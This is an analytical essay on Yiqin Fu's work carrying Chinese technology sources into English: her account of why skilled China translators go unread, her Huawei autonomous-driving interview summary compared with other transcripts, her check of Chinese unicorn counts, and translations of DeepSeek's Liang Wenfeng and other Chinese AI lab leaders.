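# Yiqin Fu and the translation of Chinese technology and AI discourse into English

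## Who Yiqin Fu is and why she thinks good translators of China are scarce

Yiqin Fu is a Chinese-born technology policy researcher who trained in political science and law and writes in Chinese and English. Some of her English writing brings Chinese material on technology to readers who cannot read the originals. In 2021 she published an English version of an interview with a Huawei director and a piece checking claims about Chinese start-ups against Chinese data. In February 2022 she published an essay on why the people best able to explain China to Americans reach so few of them. Its examples come from law and politics, and it predates most foreign interest in Chinese AI companies. The same difficulty applies to those companies because their founders often explain their plans in Chinese.

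Five Chinese developers matter most here. All of them release open-weight models, that is, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

- **DeepSeek**, the Hangzhou company behind the R1 model, which Liang Wenfeng founded in July 2023 with the backing of the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an article in an English-language newsletter on Chinese technology.
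- **Qwen**, the model family of the e-commerce group Alibaba, in development long before DeepSeek became famous abroad, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out.
- **Moonshot**, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models under Yang Zhilin; its Kimi K3 surprised the American industry in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.
- **Zhipu**, also called Z.ai, the Beijing start-up that Tang Jie founded and that had just gone public when ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* described it.
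- **MiniMax**, a start-up whose M2 model Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counts among the milestones of open AI.

Others, including the outlet ChinaTalk, have translated the words of these companies' leaders. Fu's essay is about the conditions all such translators work in.

### Career and outlets

Fu writes in an undated note about herself that she grew up in China and spent many of her formative years in the United States and Britain. She earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. She then worked in New Haven and Beijing as a research associate at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, which studies Chinese law and relations with China. She had left by February 2022, when she disclosed it as a past job in a footnote to her essay.

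She went from Yale to Stanford for a doctorate in political science. The Carnegie Endowment's *Yiqin Fu*, an apparently later profile, adds that she is also studying for a law degree at Stanford. It gives her research fields as the political economy of technological innovation and, second, statistical methodology. It also lists research fellowships at the Center for the Governance of AI and at AI Futures, during which she studied the governance of open-source technology and led policy workshops for technical people in Africa and Latin America. Her visiting post at Carnegie, a think tank in Washington, had ended by 2026. She worked there on American AI policy, so her expertise is not limited to China. The profile gives no dates for any of these posts.

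Fu keeps a blog in Chinese, contributes to the Chinese edition of the *Financial Times*, and reposts selected pieces in English on a personal site. The China posts she lists there run from 2018 to 2023. One of the earliest compares six machine translation services, including Google's and Baidu's, and the newest is "The Ever Changing Theories of China and AI". She has also written for *The Atlantic*, *Foreign Policy* and Bloomberg.

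Her academic work uses different methods to study a related subject. *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?* (Fu, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports a survey experiment among urban Chinese residents. Respondents saw the government as more legitimate when law enforcement was professional and consistent, even when the law being enforced censored online speech. Foreign readers might not guess this, and finding it out took researchers who could ask the question in Chinese.

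### Six skills in one person

Fu (2022), in *The Hurdle to Greater U.S.-China Understanding*, begins with two of her former Yale colleagues, Jeremy Daum and Changhao Wei, whom she places among a handful of people in the world most capable of explaining Chinese law to Americans. Both, she writes, have the same six skills:

1. native or near-native Chinese;
2. native or near-native English;
3. expert knowledge of Chinese legal language;
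4. expert knowledge of American legal language;
5. expert knowledge of Chinese political culture, including many years of living in it, which helps them interpret a law and judge how strictly officials will enforce it;
6. expert knowledge of American political culture, also from long experience, which helps them find the right analogies.

The last two items distinguish her list from an ordinary job description for a translator. A correct English sentence about a Chinese statute can still mislead if the reader assumes officials enforce the statute as written, or if the nearest American comparison is a bad one.

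Daum, one of the two men on the list, founded China Law Translate, a website of open-source English translations and analysis of Chinese laws. He lived in China for many years before returning to the United States, according to The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025), and has co-written a book on American death penalty law for Chinese readers, according to ChinaFile's *Jeremy Daum*. Wei, by contrast, grew up in China, according to Table.Media's *The People's Congress has never rejected anything*, and has a law degree from Harvard, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Changhao Wei*. NPC Observer started in October 2016, and Wei (2025), in *About NPC Observer Monthly*, describes the site as a way to help English readers understand China's national legislature.

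Fu doesn't estimate how rare the combination is, but a hypothetical calculation shows why it would be rare. If one in ten people had each skill, and having one made the others no more likely, one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six.

Real skills cluster, though, and clustering changes the sum a great deal. The general rule for two skills A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A),

so what matters for each further skill is how common it is among people who already have the earlier ones. Someone with native Chinese is much likelier than a random stranger to know Chinese politics from experience. Suppose, then, that half the people with the language also know the political culture, and that half of those know the legal vocabulary as well. The Chinese half of the list now has 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, of the million: 25,000 people. Give the American half the same odds, keep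 the two halves independent of each other, and 625 people have all six skills, where before there was one.

Having one half may also make a person less likely to have the other, since time spent living in Beijing is time away from Washington. If only 0.5 per cent of those with the Chinese half also have the American half, the pool shrinks from 625 to 125. Every figure here is made up, and the true pool could be larger or smaller. But the exercise shows that the bottleneck is finding both kinds of experience in one person, since each is fairly common by itself.

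For texts about AI, technical knowledge would replace the two legal items. The overlap should be greater because Chinese AI researchers read and publish in English, but the items on political culture would be just as hard.

### Why the qualified go unread

After setting out the six skills, Fu observes that Daum and Wei are not the most widely read and cited commentators when the "social credit score" is in the news, even though their analysis is free. In the essay, she tries to explain why such good work does not reach more readers. She says little directly about why so few people have the six skills in the first place.

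Her model comes from the economist George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons"), but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and the average gets worse. In Fu's version, the buyers are readers, journalists and newsroom editors, who cannot judge commentary on China because they lack the skills needed to write it well. In her example, a reader scores 20 out of 100 on language, 30 on law and 10 on political culture. One commentator scores 60, 30 and 20, and another scores 90, 80 and 70, but the reader cannot tell the two apart. Fu argues that because readers cannot judge quality, the commentary that speaks to their existing fears wins.

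Social credit is her main example. People who read the rules and studied how officials applied them described a rather dull system for recording penalties and sharing them between government departments. It dealt mainly with businesses and used mostly information that the state already collected, such as failed food safety checks. Many mainstream outlets told readers that by 2020 everyone in China would have an algorithmic score covering their friends and their diet. Fu quotes Daum's explanation that Americans already had a floating anxiety about a digital caste system and found a name for it in "social credit". In a footnote, she grants that the potential of such systems deserves concern, but she objects that the coverage blurred what was happening with what might happen one day.

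The used-car analogy is loose in one respect, because Akerlof's good sellers leave the market, whereas Daum and Wei have kept publishing without pay and lose out on attention instead. Fu comes closer to explaining a shortage when she discusses translation itself. She writes that because she reads no Russian, she could choose between English versions of *Anna Karenina* only by how pleasant the English sounded, although faithfulness to the Russian should matter far more. A translator who balances the two works harder than one who polishes the English, but earns about the same or less. In a footnote, she applies this to English books translated into Chinese. Readers cannot judge the work or will not pay for better, so careful translators go without fair pay and awful translations take over. Fu does not draw the conclusion herself, but this suggests why good translators are scarce, since few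 people will spend fifteen years acquiring skills that their customers cannot judge.

Fu also raises the possibility that readers can tell good commentary from bad but prefer the bad because it suits their feelings. She calls this plausible, and argues only that poor work could still dominate even if every reader sincerely wanted quality. If the problem is ignorance, people who know the subject should choose better sources, but knowledge should help much less if the problem is motivated reasoning. Fu offers no data that would distinguish the two explanations, and the social credit story fits both.

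Her remedies mostly assume that ignorance is a large part of the problem. Readers could tie their own payoffs to events in China, through prediction markets or its financial markets, so that they lose something when their beliefs are false. They could learn more themselves or, more realistically, follow people whose skills differ from their own. They could give more weight to systematic evidence, such as research on how China's Belt and Road infrastructure projects are financed, than to short opinion pieces about "debt-trap diplomacy". And experts could share any analysis they find reasonable, including work whose conclusions they reject, because outsiders cannot distinguish an honest disagreement from a falsehood. Fu admits that these proposals have weaknesses, including that interpreting data also takes expertise and that experts may misjudge how expert they are. None of the four proposals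 trains or pays translators, so if the real constraint is the supply of people with the six skills, her remedies do not ease it.

### How lopsided the problem is

Fu sees the information problem as mutual. Chinese readers also struggle to judge commentary on the United States, and nationalism sells in China, partly because the media environment is closed. David Moser, a scholar of China who taught in Beijing, argues in *A Fearful Asymmetry* (2020) that the ignorance is mostly American. He points to about 370,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2019, compared with some 11,000 Americans studying in China in 2017–18. He also cites an estimate that over 300 million people in China were learning English. Chinese volunteers subtitle American television, and millions of clips from American talk shows circulate in China.

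These figures measure exposure, which does not guarantee the judgement Fu is writing about. Moser's example of serious Chinese programming is a series by a nationalist professor, which he describes as both better grounded than American punditry and vetted propaganda. His direct evidence that Chinese people understand America better is also thin, consisting largely of conversations with people such as Beijing taxi drivers. His numbers do help explain the supply of translators, though. A country with hundreds of millions of learners of English will produce many more people who can work between the languages than a country where few study Chinese, so most of them will probably come from the Chinese side, as Wei and Fu both did.

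Two episodes in Moser's article support Fu's view that available expertise goes unused. In February 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* called China the "real sick man of Asia" in a headline, reviving an old insult, and Beijing expelled three of the paper's reporters in response. All three knew China well and had no part in the headline, and Moser has no doubt they would have advised against it. A few months later an English translation of the novelist Fang Fang's diary of the Wuhan lockdown came out. Americans were living through something similar, but the book drew little press coverage and few readers.

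The six-skill standard is more open to doubt. Fifteen researchers who work on China, most of them at European universities, disagreed in interviews about how much Chinese their work requires. Nearly all thought the language important. Some wanted researchers to be able to follow conversations between professionals, while others thought it enough to read the vocabulary of one's own specialty and manage everyday conversation. One said that advanced Chinese could not be necessary, because otherwise many people would be unable to study the country. An ethnographer needs to speak the language, while a historian can get by on reading it. The interviewers recruited mainly from their own contacts, so the range of opinions is more informative than how many people held each one. The scholars were also describing what research requires, which differs from what it takes to explain a statute to the American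 public.

One of them regretted that the years spent learning about China had left less time for studying method. The same competition between skills cut the hypothetical pool from 625 to 125. Another recalled a book editor who pressed for a harsher chapter than the evidence seemed to warrant. An editor of scholarly work can presumably judge quality better than a newspaper reader can, so this single anecdote gives some support to motivated reasoning, the explanation that Fu set aside.

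The interviews also suggest a way around this scarcity, which is to divide the six skills among several people and software. A native speaker of Chinese can work with an American lawyer, and software can do a first pass. Several of the researchers used one or both of these methods, but they doubted how far this could go. One used machine translation to skim documents and still needed enough Chinese to notice when the output was wrong, or when a familiar English word stood for a different Chinese concept. A team therefore needs at least one member who can recognize the limits of the others' knowledge, and that person has to know a fair amount about both countries. This standard is lower than Fu's, and it is probably the one that most working translation of Chinese technology has to meet.

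## How Fu carries Chinese sources into English: an interview and a dataset

Fu did this kind of work herself in two 2021 blog posts, the Huawei interview in April and the start-up check in June. Neither is a sentence-by-sentence translation of the Chinese. She says almost nothing in her own voice in the April post, while the June post is mostly her own judgement about which figures to trust.

### A Huawei interview in outline

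Su Jing was then head of Autonomous Driving Solutions, the Huawei unit that develops self-driving systems for other companies' cars. On 16 April 2021, just before the Shanghai motor show, he took journalists' questions about the first car to carry the system, BAIC Group's Arcfox Alpha-S. Two days later, Fu (2021) condensed his answers into *Interview with Su Jing, Director of Huawei Autonomous Driving Solutions (ADS)*, an English summary translation of about 1,200 words that selects and reorders what Su said and quotes some of it in translation.

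She drops the journalists' questions and sorts the answers by topic, from release dates and testing to disputes over sensors and data. Most entries are plain notes on facts such as the team's size (2,000 people) and the ten-year wait for profit. She quotes Su directly only for his most pointed lines. He says car makers think of adding a computer to a car, while Huawei starts with the computer: "Once we build a giant computer, we can put a car in it."

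Fu calls Su candid in her introduction and explains a few terms, noting that at "L2" the driver is legally responsible. (At Level 2 on the industry's scale, the car assists a driver who must supervise it constantly. At Level 4, it drives itself within set limits.) She doesn't say whether she believes him, and she doesn't explain lidar, the laser sensor in several of his arguments. When a quotation needs extra words to make sense, she adds them in square brackets to distinguish them from Su's.

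Some of his claims were bound to interest people outside China. In Fu's version, companies that run robotaxis, or taxis without drivers, are doomed because they would have to solve every edge case, meaning every rare situation a car might meet. Robotaxis should come only after several million self-driving cars have been on the road for years, and Su expects that market to be Huawei's "eventually, but not now". He also holds that the bottleneck is algorithms and not data. And he has little time for the industry's favourite measure of progress, miles per intervention, or MPI:

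MPI = miles driven ÷ number of times a human had to take over

Su complains that a company can choose which miles to count. For example, a fleet of 100 cars that drives 100,000 miles in a year with 500 human interventions has an MPI of 200. If the 20 cars on the quietest roads drove 20,000 of those miles with 10 interventions, the company could instead publish an MPI of 2,000, using only real miles. In Fu's translation, Su admits that Huawei "can achieve 1,000 MPI in Shanghai", and Fu adds in brackets "if we cherry-pick our data". Su says Huawei falls short across all its driving, and he thinks Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does too.

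### The same session at greater length

The journalist Chris Zheng published a much longer transcript of an interview on the same date, titled *Conversation with Huawei's Intelligent Driving President, Su Qing*. It has the same staff and budget figures, the same story about a client who refused a tower of sensors on the roof, and the same bet that not even Waymo could reach 1,000. Both texts almost certainly come from the same session, though Zheng merged questions from several outlets and Fu may have worked from another outlet's notes.

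ChatGPT produced the English text of the transcript on the car site 42HOW, so it calls for caution. Another English version on the investing platform Moomoo, Zheng's *Dialogue Huawei Intelligent driving President Su Qing* (2021), also reads like machine output. Where both versions differ from Fu's in the same way, the difference probably comes from her or her source.

Fu's entry begins by saying that MPI is not a useful metric. In both transcripts, Su begins by saying roughly the opposite, that he knows of no better measure of self-driving, and then warns that the result depends heavily on the method, the place and the time. A few lines later, Fu's entry does record that Su trusts a figure covering all of a company's past driving, so a careful reader can work out his position.

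Fu's bracketed wording also changes the tone of Su's remark. Su said that Huawei could reach 1,000 in Shanghai by the "so-called California statistical method", a dig at rivals who test there. Fu's "cherry-pick" makes it sound more like a confession. The paraphrase is fair in substance, since Su had just described that method as choosing good samples and good periods. Fu may also have changed the unit. The journalist had asked about 1,000 kilometres, or 621 miles, so if Su answered in kilometres, Fu's 1,000 miles overstates the distance by about 60 per cent.

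Su's claim about robotaxis was narrower than Fu's version of it. He said that, in his personal opinion, companies whose commercial goal is robotaxis are finished. Fu's "all robotaxi companies" includes firms with other business, such as Baidu, which runs robotaxis and sells driving software to car makers. Zheng Wen, a commentator on the car industry, also shortened the line when he quoted it that summer as a statement that companies doing robotaxis at this stage are all dead.

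The loss of the questions matters most for the claim about data. Su had said that self-driving might take millions of cars, and a journalist pointed out that Tesla already had a million. Su replied that Tesla's data was poor in quality and came from too few kinds of sensor, and that what Huawei lacked was algorithms. Fu's version, "Data is not the bottleneck now. Algorithms are", reads as a claim about the whole field. With the question restored, it reads as Su's defence of Huawei, a supplier whose first car was not yet on sale and which depended heavily on car makers for data, as a BYD employee observed in Zheng Wen's article. Su may still have been right, but he had an obvious reason to argue that data was not the problem.

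One of Fu's quotations seems to combine two of Su's answers. Su favours early fusion, which feeds raw readings from every sensor into the neural networks together, over late fusion, which interprets each sensor separately and then combines the results. In Fu's version, he says that companies that talk about late fusion get their scripts from the marketing team. In the transcripts, he says this about one unnamed company, after a journalist describes its plan to test radar and lidar as one system and cameras as another, and then multiply the two failure rates. If each system fails in one situation out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together in one out of a million. Su calls this multiplication absurd because extra sensors don't help with most of the hard cases. If he is right, the two systems will often fail in the same situations, and joint failures will be far more common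 than one in a million. Fu's version includes the remark about marketing but omits this argument.

Two smaller entries look like plain mistakes. Fu puts 1,200 people in perception, the part of the system that recognises what is around the car, but in both transcripts 1,200 is the total for all the algorithm teams. She also writes that Huawei gets "Tier 1 data" from car makers, but Su was talking about the willingness of Tier 1 suppliers, which sell parts directly to car makers, to give Huawei raw radar readings.

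The machine versions contain worse mistakes, which show how much Fu's knowledge of the industry helped. She reports Su's view that prediction and "planning and control", the software that decides what the car does next, lag far behind perception. In ChatGPT's English, "predicting and regulation are the real challenges". Most readers would take "regulation" to mean the law, which Su says elsewhere is not the obstacle. The mistake probably comes from *guikong*, industry shorthand for planning and control, whose first character also begins several Chinese words for rules. The 42HOW text also swaps the names of two driving modes, and Moomoo's version translates Volkswagen's Chinese name literally, as "the public". Fu was already interested in translation software in 2018, when she compared six services, including Microsoft's, Tencent's, Sogou's and NetEase's.

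### What Su sounded like

Fu's summary keeps little of Su's manner. In the transcripts, Su says nobody could beat him into working on robotaxis, and jokes that China already has them, except that the "Robo" is a person. Fu keeps his reasoning, that Chinese ride-hailing is cheap and good, but drops the joke. When a journalist asks where Huawei ranks in China, Su answers that it is definitely first. Fu leaves out this boast, which Zheng put in the headline.

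Other omissions affect what a reader would conclude about the product. Su told the journalists that the algorithm in the cars they had tried was only 30 to 40 per cent complete. Fu leaves this out, though she mentions the car's trouble with a delivery rider cutting in from behind and gives the date when the car would go on sale, seven or eight months later. She also omits what may be the most useful passage in the interview for a reader interested in Chinese regulation, in which Su argues for separating what a car can do from who is legally liable for it. Otherwise, he said, nervous car makers would offer features so safe as to be useless.

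At a conference on 8 July, Su Jing said that Tesla's accident rate had been quite high for years and that the accidents were very similar, "from the first person killed to the most recent one" (the English wording is from 42HOW's *Huawei's response to Su Jing's "dismissal"*). Later that month Huawei removed him from his post. Its press office first called this a normal personnel adjustment, but the company then said the reason was his inappropriate comments about Tesla, according to Pandaily's *Su Jing Quits As Head of Huawei's Intelligent Driving Product Division*, which also reports that he later left Huawei.

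The English wording of this remark also depends on who translated it. Pandaily shortens it to a claim that Teslas are "killing people", which is harsher than the longer quotation. The 42HOW text mistranslates what Su says he supports as "bicycle intelligence", because the Chinese word for a single vehicle can also mean a bicycle.

Zheng Wen connects the removal to Huawei's trouble with its customers. Car makers feared that a supplier of complete driving systems would become the "soul" of their cars, as the chairman of one of them, SAIC, had put it in June. In April Su had told journalists that the robotaxi market would definitely be "mine", which Fu softened to "ours" in her translation.

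Su's robotaxi forecast looks poor in 2026. Gunz (2026) reports in *Robo(taxi) wars* that Waymo is easy to hail in several American cities, and the consultants Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) find in *中国无人驾驶出租车上路* that leading Chinese operators are running without drivers and are close to commercial scale. Huawei planned only low-speed urban pilots of Level 4 driving for the year, according to AutoTechInsight's *Huawei outlines Level 3-to-Level 4 autonomy rollout with 2026 low-speed pilots*. Su expected Huawei to win the market eventually, but he never said when.

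### Counting Chinese unicorns

Tables circulating online in mid-2021 showed China adding 14 unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion) in 2020 and three in the first half of 2021, against 73 and 126 in the United States. The data came from CB Insights, an American business analytics firm. Fu (2021) writes in *No, the Chinese Start-Up World Is Not Collapsing* that the numbers seemed wrong to her. She spent more than 12 hours checking them against Chinese sources and concluded that CB Insights had missed over 90 per cent of the new Chinese unicorns in that period.

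Fu started with ITJuzi, a Chinese database of start-ups, which often differed from the annual reports of the Evergrande Research Institute, another source that Chinese financial media cite widely. She also lists press reports and two services, Tianyancha and Qichacha, that collect records from government business registries and block visitors from outside China. Even for people who read Chinese, ITJuzi takes extra work if they start from a company's English name. Fu says the work would have taken even longer if she hadn't already been maintaining a related dataset for her research.

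Fu's claim that CB Insights missed over 90 per cent of companies is hard to reconcile with the rest of her post. CB Insights listed 17 companies, 14 in 2020 and three in the first half of 2021. If those were less than a tenth of the true total, the total must be more than 170. Yet Fu also wonders why there were so many discrepancies among "50ish prominent companies". If there were 50 in all, CB Insights missed 33, or 66 per cent. If she means 50 in each period, it missed 83 out of 100. The claim holds for the first half of 2021 alone, when listing three out of 50 would mean missing 94 per cent, but she applies it to 2020 as well. It would also hold if most of the 17 were wrong, which she doesn't suggest. Fu charts her corrected series against the CB Insights data but doesn't state the totals in the text, so the written post doesn't resolve the contradiction.

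Her main conclusion would hold even if the figure were much lower than 90 per cent. Even 50 new unicorns in 18 months would be about three times the CB Insights count and would not amount to a collapse. She advises readers to be most suspicious of incredible data when it agrees with what they already believe, and she wrote something similar about social credit eight months later.

Fu asked a friend at the investment firm Hillhouse about the gap, who said that analytics firms take their data from media reports, and that founders and investors often keep funding rounds quiet. Many large investors therefore build their own databases from the government registries. This accounts well for the disagreements between ITJuzi and Evergrande, but less well for CB Insights doing so much worse, since unannounced rounds should be missing from the Chinese databases too. A more likely reason is that the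 Chinese press covered many rounds that the English-language press ignored, though Fu doesn't test this.

Another cause she gives is that the CB Insights table lists only current unicorns, so it leaves out companies that have since gone public or been acquired. That would distort a count for 2017, her example, far more than one for the first half of 2021.

Fu says she didn't check the American or European figures and assumed they were largely accurate. If CB Insights missed companies there too, her correction overstates China's relative position. She also says she didn't have time to correct the Chinese figures from before 2020. Part of any rise in 2020 may therefore come from the correction itself.

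Some of the Chinese unicorns were only technically new. JD, Didi, SF Express and a few other giants had spun off logistics and self-driving units, which immediately became unicorns. Without them, Fu notes, Europe almost matched China in 2021. She accepts that someone could read the corrected data as a Chinese decline, or as a surge of venture capital in Europe and the United States. She thinks little had changed, because Chinese funds had struggled to raise money since at least 2018.

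She also sorted the companies by industry, "crudely" in her words, because CB Insights sometimes put direct competitors in different categories. Consumer software start-ups, common among American unicorns, were almost absent in China. Fu explains that much Chinese office work still happened on paper and that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance dominated the rest. Hardware companies were plentiful, and most were in the semiconductor supply chain, which she attributes to the government's push for self-sufficiency in chips. Readers would have had trouble seeing either pattern in the original list, which included only 17 Chinese companies.

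## Reading what Chinese AI lab leaders say they want

Fu has no known post or translation about the leaders of the five labs. Of those leaders, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has left the fullest record. He gave two long interviews to 暗涌Waves, a business outlet owned by the Chinese media company 36Kr, and a transcript of a private talk he gave to investors leaked in July 2026.

### Liang's two interviews

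The first interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), appeared in May 2023, when DeepSeek was about to start. Asked why a hedge fund wanted to build large AI models, Liang says that the work has no direct connection with finance and that he has set up a separate company for it. He says the aim is human-level AI. The English translator, Cosmia Nebula, notes doubts in square brackets. For example, High-Flyer had borrowed a motto about being insanely ambitious and insanely sincere from the film director François Truffaut, but Nebula could not confirm the quotation.

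By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war in China. In ChinaTalk's annotated full translation, Liang says "our destination is AGI", or artificial general intelligence, an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. He wants original research because he thinks the real gap between China and the United States is between originality and imitation. He estimates that the best Chinese labs needed twice the computing power for the same result because their model design and training were weaker. Less efficient use of data doubled that to four times. He says a company that only wanted to sell applications could reasonably copy Meta's Llama model, but that doing so would not narrow the gap.

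He also promises never to switch to closed models. He thinks secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage is a team that knows how to innovate. He says DeepSeek sets prices that neither subsidise its customers nor bring in exorbitant profits. He would rather leave applications to other companies.

### One Chinese term for two aims

How ambitious a founder sounds in English can depend on how a translator renders 通用人工智能. The term joins *tongyong*, "general" or "general-purpose", to the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence. It can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is software that handles many kinds of task, as any current chatbot does. Only the context can show which is meant. If a founder writes that the company's goal is 通用人工智能, a translator could describe the company as trying to match the human mind or as improving a chatbot.

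Context shows that Liang means AGI rather than general-purpose AI. He spoke of human-level AI in 2023, and in 2024 he guessed that AGI might take two, five or ten years. That guess would make little sense if he meant general-purpose AI, which his company was already selling. In the 2026 transcript, he mostly uses the English letters "AGI".

However, that transcript contains an error that, if translated faithfully, would make Liang appear to dismiss his own company's goal. In one Chinese text, an investor asks whether DeepSeek will move on to 通用智能, "general intelligence", once its models can keep learning after training. Liang replies that building it by hand today would be tiring, take a lot of data and labour, and be poor value. Earlier in the talk, he makes the same complaint about 具身智能, "embodied intelligence", which means robots. Whoever prepared the text almost certainly wrote "general"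 instead of "embodied".

### Catfish or disruptor

MR Online, the website of the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, carries another English version of the 2024 interview. It calls the outlet An Yong, from the Chinese half of its name, where ChinaTalk has Waves and Cosmia Nebula has DarkWaves. The two versions differ from the first exchange:

| | ChinaTalk | MR Online |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Some say you've become the industry's catfish." | "Some say you are a disruptor in the market." |
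| Liang's answer | "We didn't mean to become a catfish — we just accidentally became a catfish." | "We never intended to be a disruptor; it just happened by accident." |

ChinaTalk keeps the Chinese image of a catfish and adds a note that it probably comes from *Blossoms Shanghai*, a television series in which catfish stand for market disruptors. The image more likely comes from the "catfish effect", a stock phrase in Chinese business writing for a newcomer who makes lazy incumbents work harder. The phrase comes from a story about fishermen who put a catfish among their sardines to keep them moving. MR Online's "disruptor" needs no note, but American founders use the word to praise themselves, so Liang seems to decline a compliment in that version, while in ChinaTalk's he plays down having made his competitors work harder. The versions agree on his aims, since in both he says he didn't plan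 the price war.

ChinaTalk often prints the Chinese beside its English, which helps readers notice smaller losses in translation. Liang calls it "a pointless exercise" to apply the business logic of the internet to AI, followed in brackets by the idiom 刻舟求剑, about a man who drops his sword from a moving boat and cuts a notch in the side to mark where it fell. Liang's point is more specific than "pointless" suggests. The industry is changing, so a plan fixed today will no longer fit. He told the investors much the same in 2026, saying that discussing commercial plans at any time in the previous three years would have been a waste of time.

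### The leaked investor meeting

The transcript contains more of Liang's reasoning than the interviews do, but it is less authoritative. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and that DeepSeek had not responded to questions. Their sources said DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors, which suggests that the transcript was not completely invented.

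Other reports came before the leak. In May, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang told investors open AGI research would come before commercialization. In June, *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a "four-hour meeting" that was already well known. The meeting and its main message are therefore fairly well established, but any particular sentence in the leak might be wrong.

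Several English versions followed. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) presents 118 remarks that the news outlet Tencent Tech had sorted by topic. The China newsletter Sinocism (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to translate another outlet's text, edited the translation and published it alongside the Chinese. The Low Down published only selected questions and answers, and noted that parts of the transcript were sensitive.

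In Wu's English translation, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession. Wu suspects a transcription error because Liang defends open release everywhere else. Wu is probably right, since a longer Chinese text has "open-sourcing" without the "not".

### Why open models and low prices go together

In 2024 Liang called open release more of a cultural act than a commercial one. In the transcript he makes a commercial argument for it. DeepSeek sells access through an API, a paid service that lets other companies' software use its models. Liang says he sets the price so that new machines pay for themselves in about ten months, which he equates with a roughly sixfold return. The figure fits machines that last five years:

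60 months of use ÷ 10 months to recover the cost = 6

Competitors can run DeepSeek's open models and sell access to them, so DeepSeek can't charge much more than it costs competitors to run the models. Suppose a request costs DeepSeek 1 yuan and it charges 6. A competitor whose cost is 8 yuan can't undercut it. If DeepSeek charged 100 yuan, a competitor whose cost is 20 could take its customers. Liang uses similar figures and concludes that openness costs DeepSeek nothing as long as it accepts a moderate margin.

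All this depends on Liang's claim that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would pay several times as much as DeepSeek to run the model, for which he gives no evidence. It also conflicts with his claim that DeepSeek could double its price and nearly double its revenue because customers would buy about as much. If DeepSeek charged 12 yuan, the competitor with costs of 8 could undercut it, and the extra revenue would not last. Once the models are open, competition enforces part of the low pricing that Liang presents as restraint. Wu adds that nobody can test Liang's claim that DeepSeek has lost nothing by opening its models, because nobody can see what would have happened had it kept them closed.

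A sixfold return is also far more than the "small profit margin above costs" of the 2024 interview. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's analysis from February 2025, which put API income at $562,027 a day and the margin at 545 per cent, implying daily costs of about $87,000. Liang may have been counting research among his costs in 2024, the cost of running the models may have dropped quickly, or "small" may have been misleading.

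### What the other labs' leaders said

On 10 January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. An influencer's account, Cyber Zen Heart, released a 40-page transcript, and ChinaTalk translated about half of it. The main speakers were Tang Jie of Zhipu; Yang Zhilin of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen; and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tencent.

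Tang, Lin and Liang did not all mean the same thing by AGI, though an English reader would see "AGI" in each case. Tang said he helped found Zhipu to make machines think a little like humans, and he hopes they may one day be conscious. Lin thinks what people now call AGI is really about solving rare problems, such as one a user has searched everywhere for help with and found no one who can solve it. His definition is close to general-purpose AI, the more modest sense of the Chinese term. Liang told his investors that he wants AI that can develop its own next version.

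Lin's explanation of Qwen's open models was also modest. His team had built a small model, with 1.8 billion parameters, for internal experiments. A junior colleague urged him to release it so that the many students who lacked the computing power for larger models could graduate on time. Later, phone makers asked for something a little bigger. Lin also said that much of Qwen's work is closely related to Alibaba Cloud customers' needs, but he thought it might be better not to build models at all unless the goal was to help all of humanity. Yao talked more about products, including how Tencent could make AI more valuable to its users.

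The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the probability was quite high. Lin said 20 per cent and called even that very optimistic. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said that Qwen used most of its own just to meet its delivery commitments.

Tang warned that China's gap with the United States might be widening, because the best American models are closed and open releases make Chinese labs feel better about their position than they should. This was an unexpected message for a newly listed company to send its shareholders, but admitting weakness is also a way to ask for help. Tang then suggested that the government could give researchers more time for real innovation, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power.

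### Promises and conduct

DeepSeek has kept its promise on open release. According to ChinaTalk, all its models since R1 have come out under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them for free. But Liang's wording has softened. In 2024 he said DeepSeek would not go closed-source, while in the transcript he says its strongest model will "probably" be open too.

In the 2024 interview, Liang said only that DeepSeek had no financing plans "in the short term", and that nothing would stop it from building applications if it needed to. Nearly two years later, in 2026, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). The Chinese article that Sinocism translated treats this as a break with Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", a slogan that leaves out both qualifications.

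Liang's 2024 remark is harder to explain away. He said that money had never been the problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. In 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek was short of computing power because China could not buy enough chips and Chinese labs had less capital than American ones. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, attribute the change to the arrival of a powerful American model. Liang gave another reason, which could also be true: the round had eased his worry about losing staff, because they now held valuable share options.

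Liang does seem uninterested in products. DeepSeek has a popular chatbot, but he told the investors that at one point the company had not wanted to keep serving its users. He also described the API business as a by-product of research that a few people could maintain, without sales staff. The business is still large, since Yang and colleagues put DeepSeek's annualized revenue at $400 million or more.

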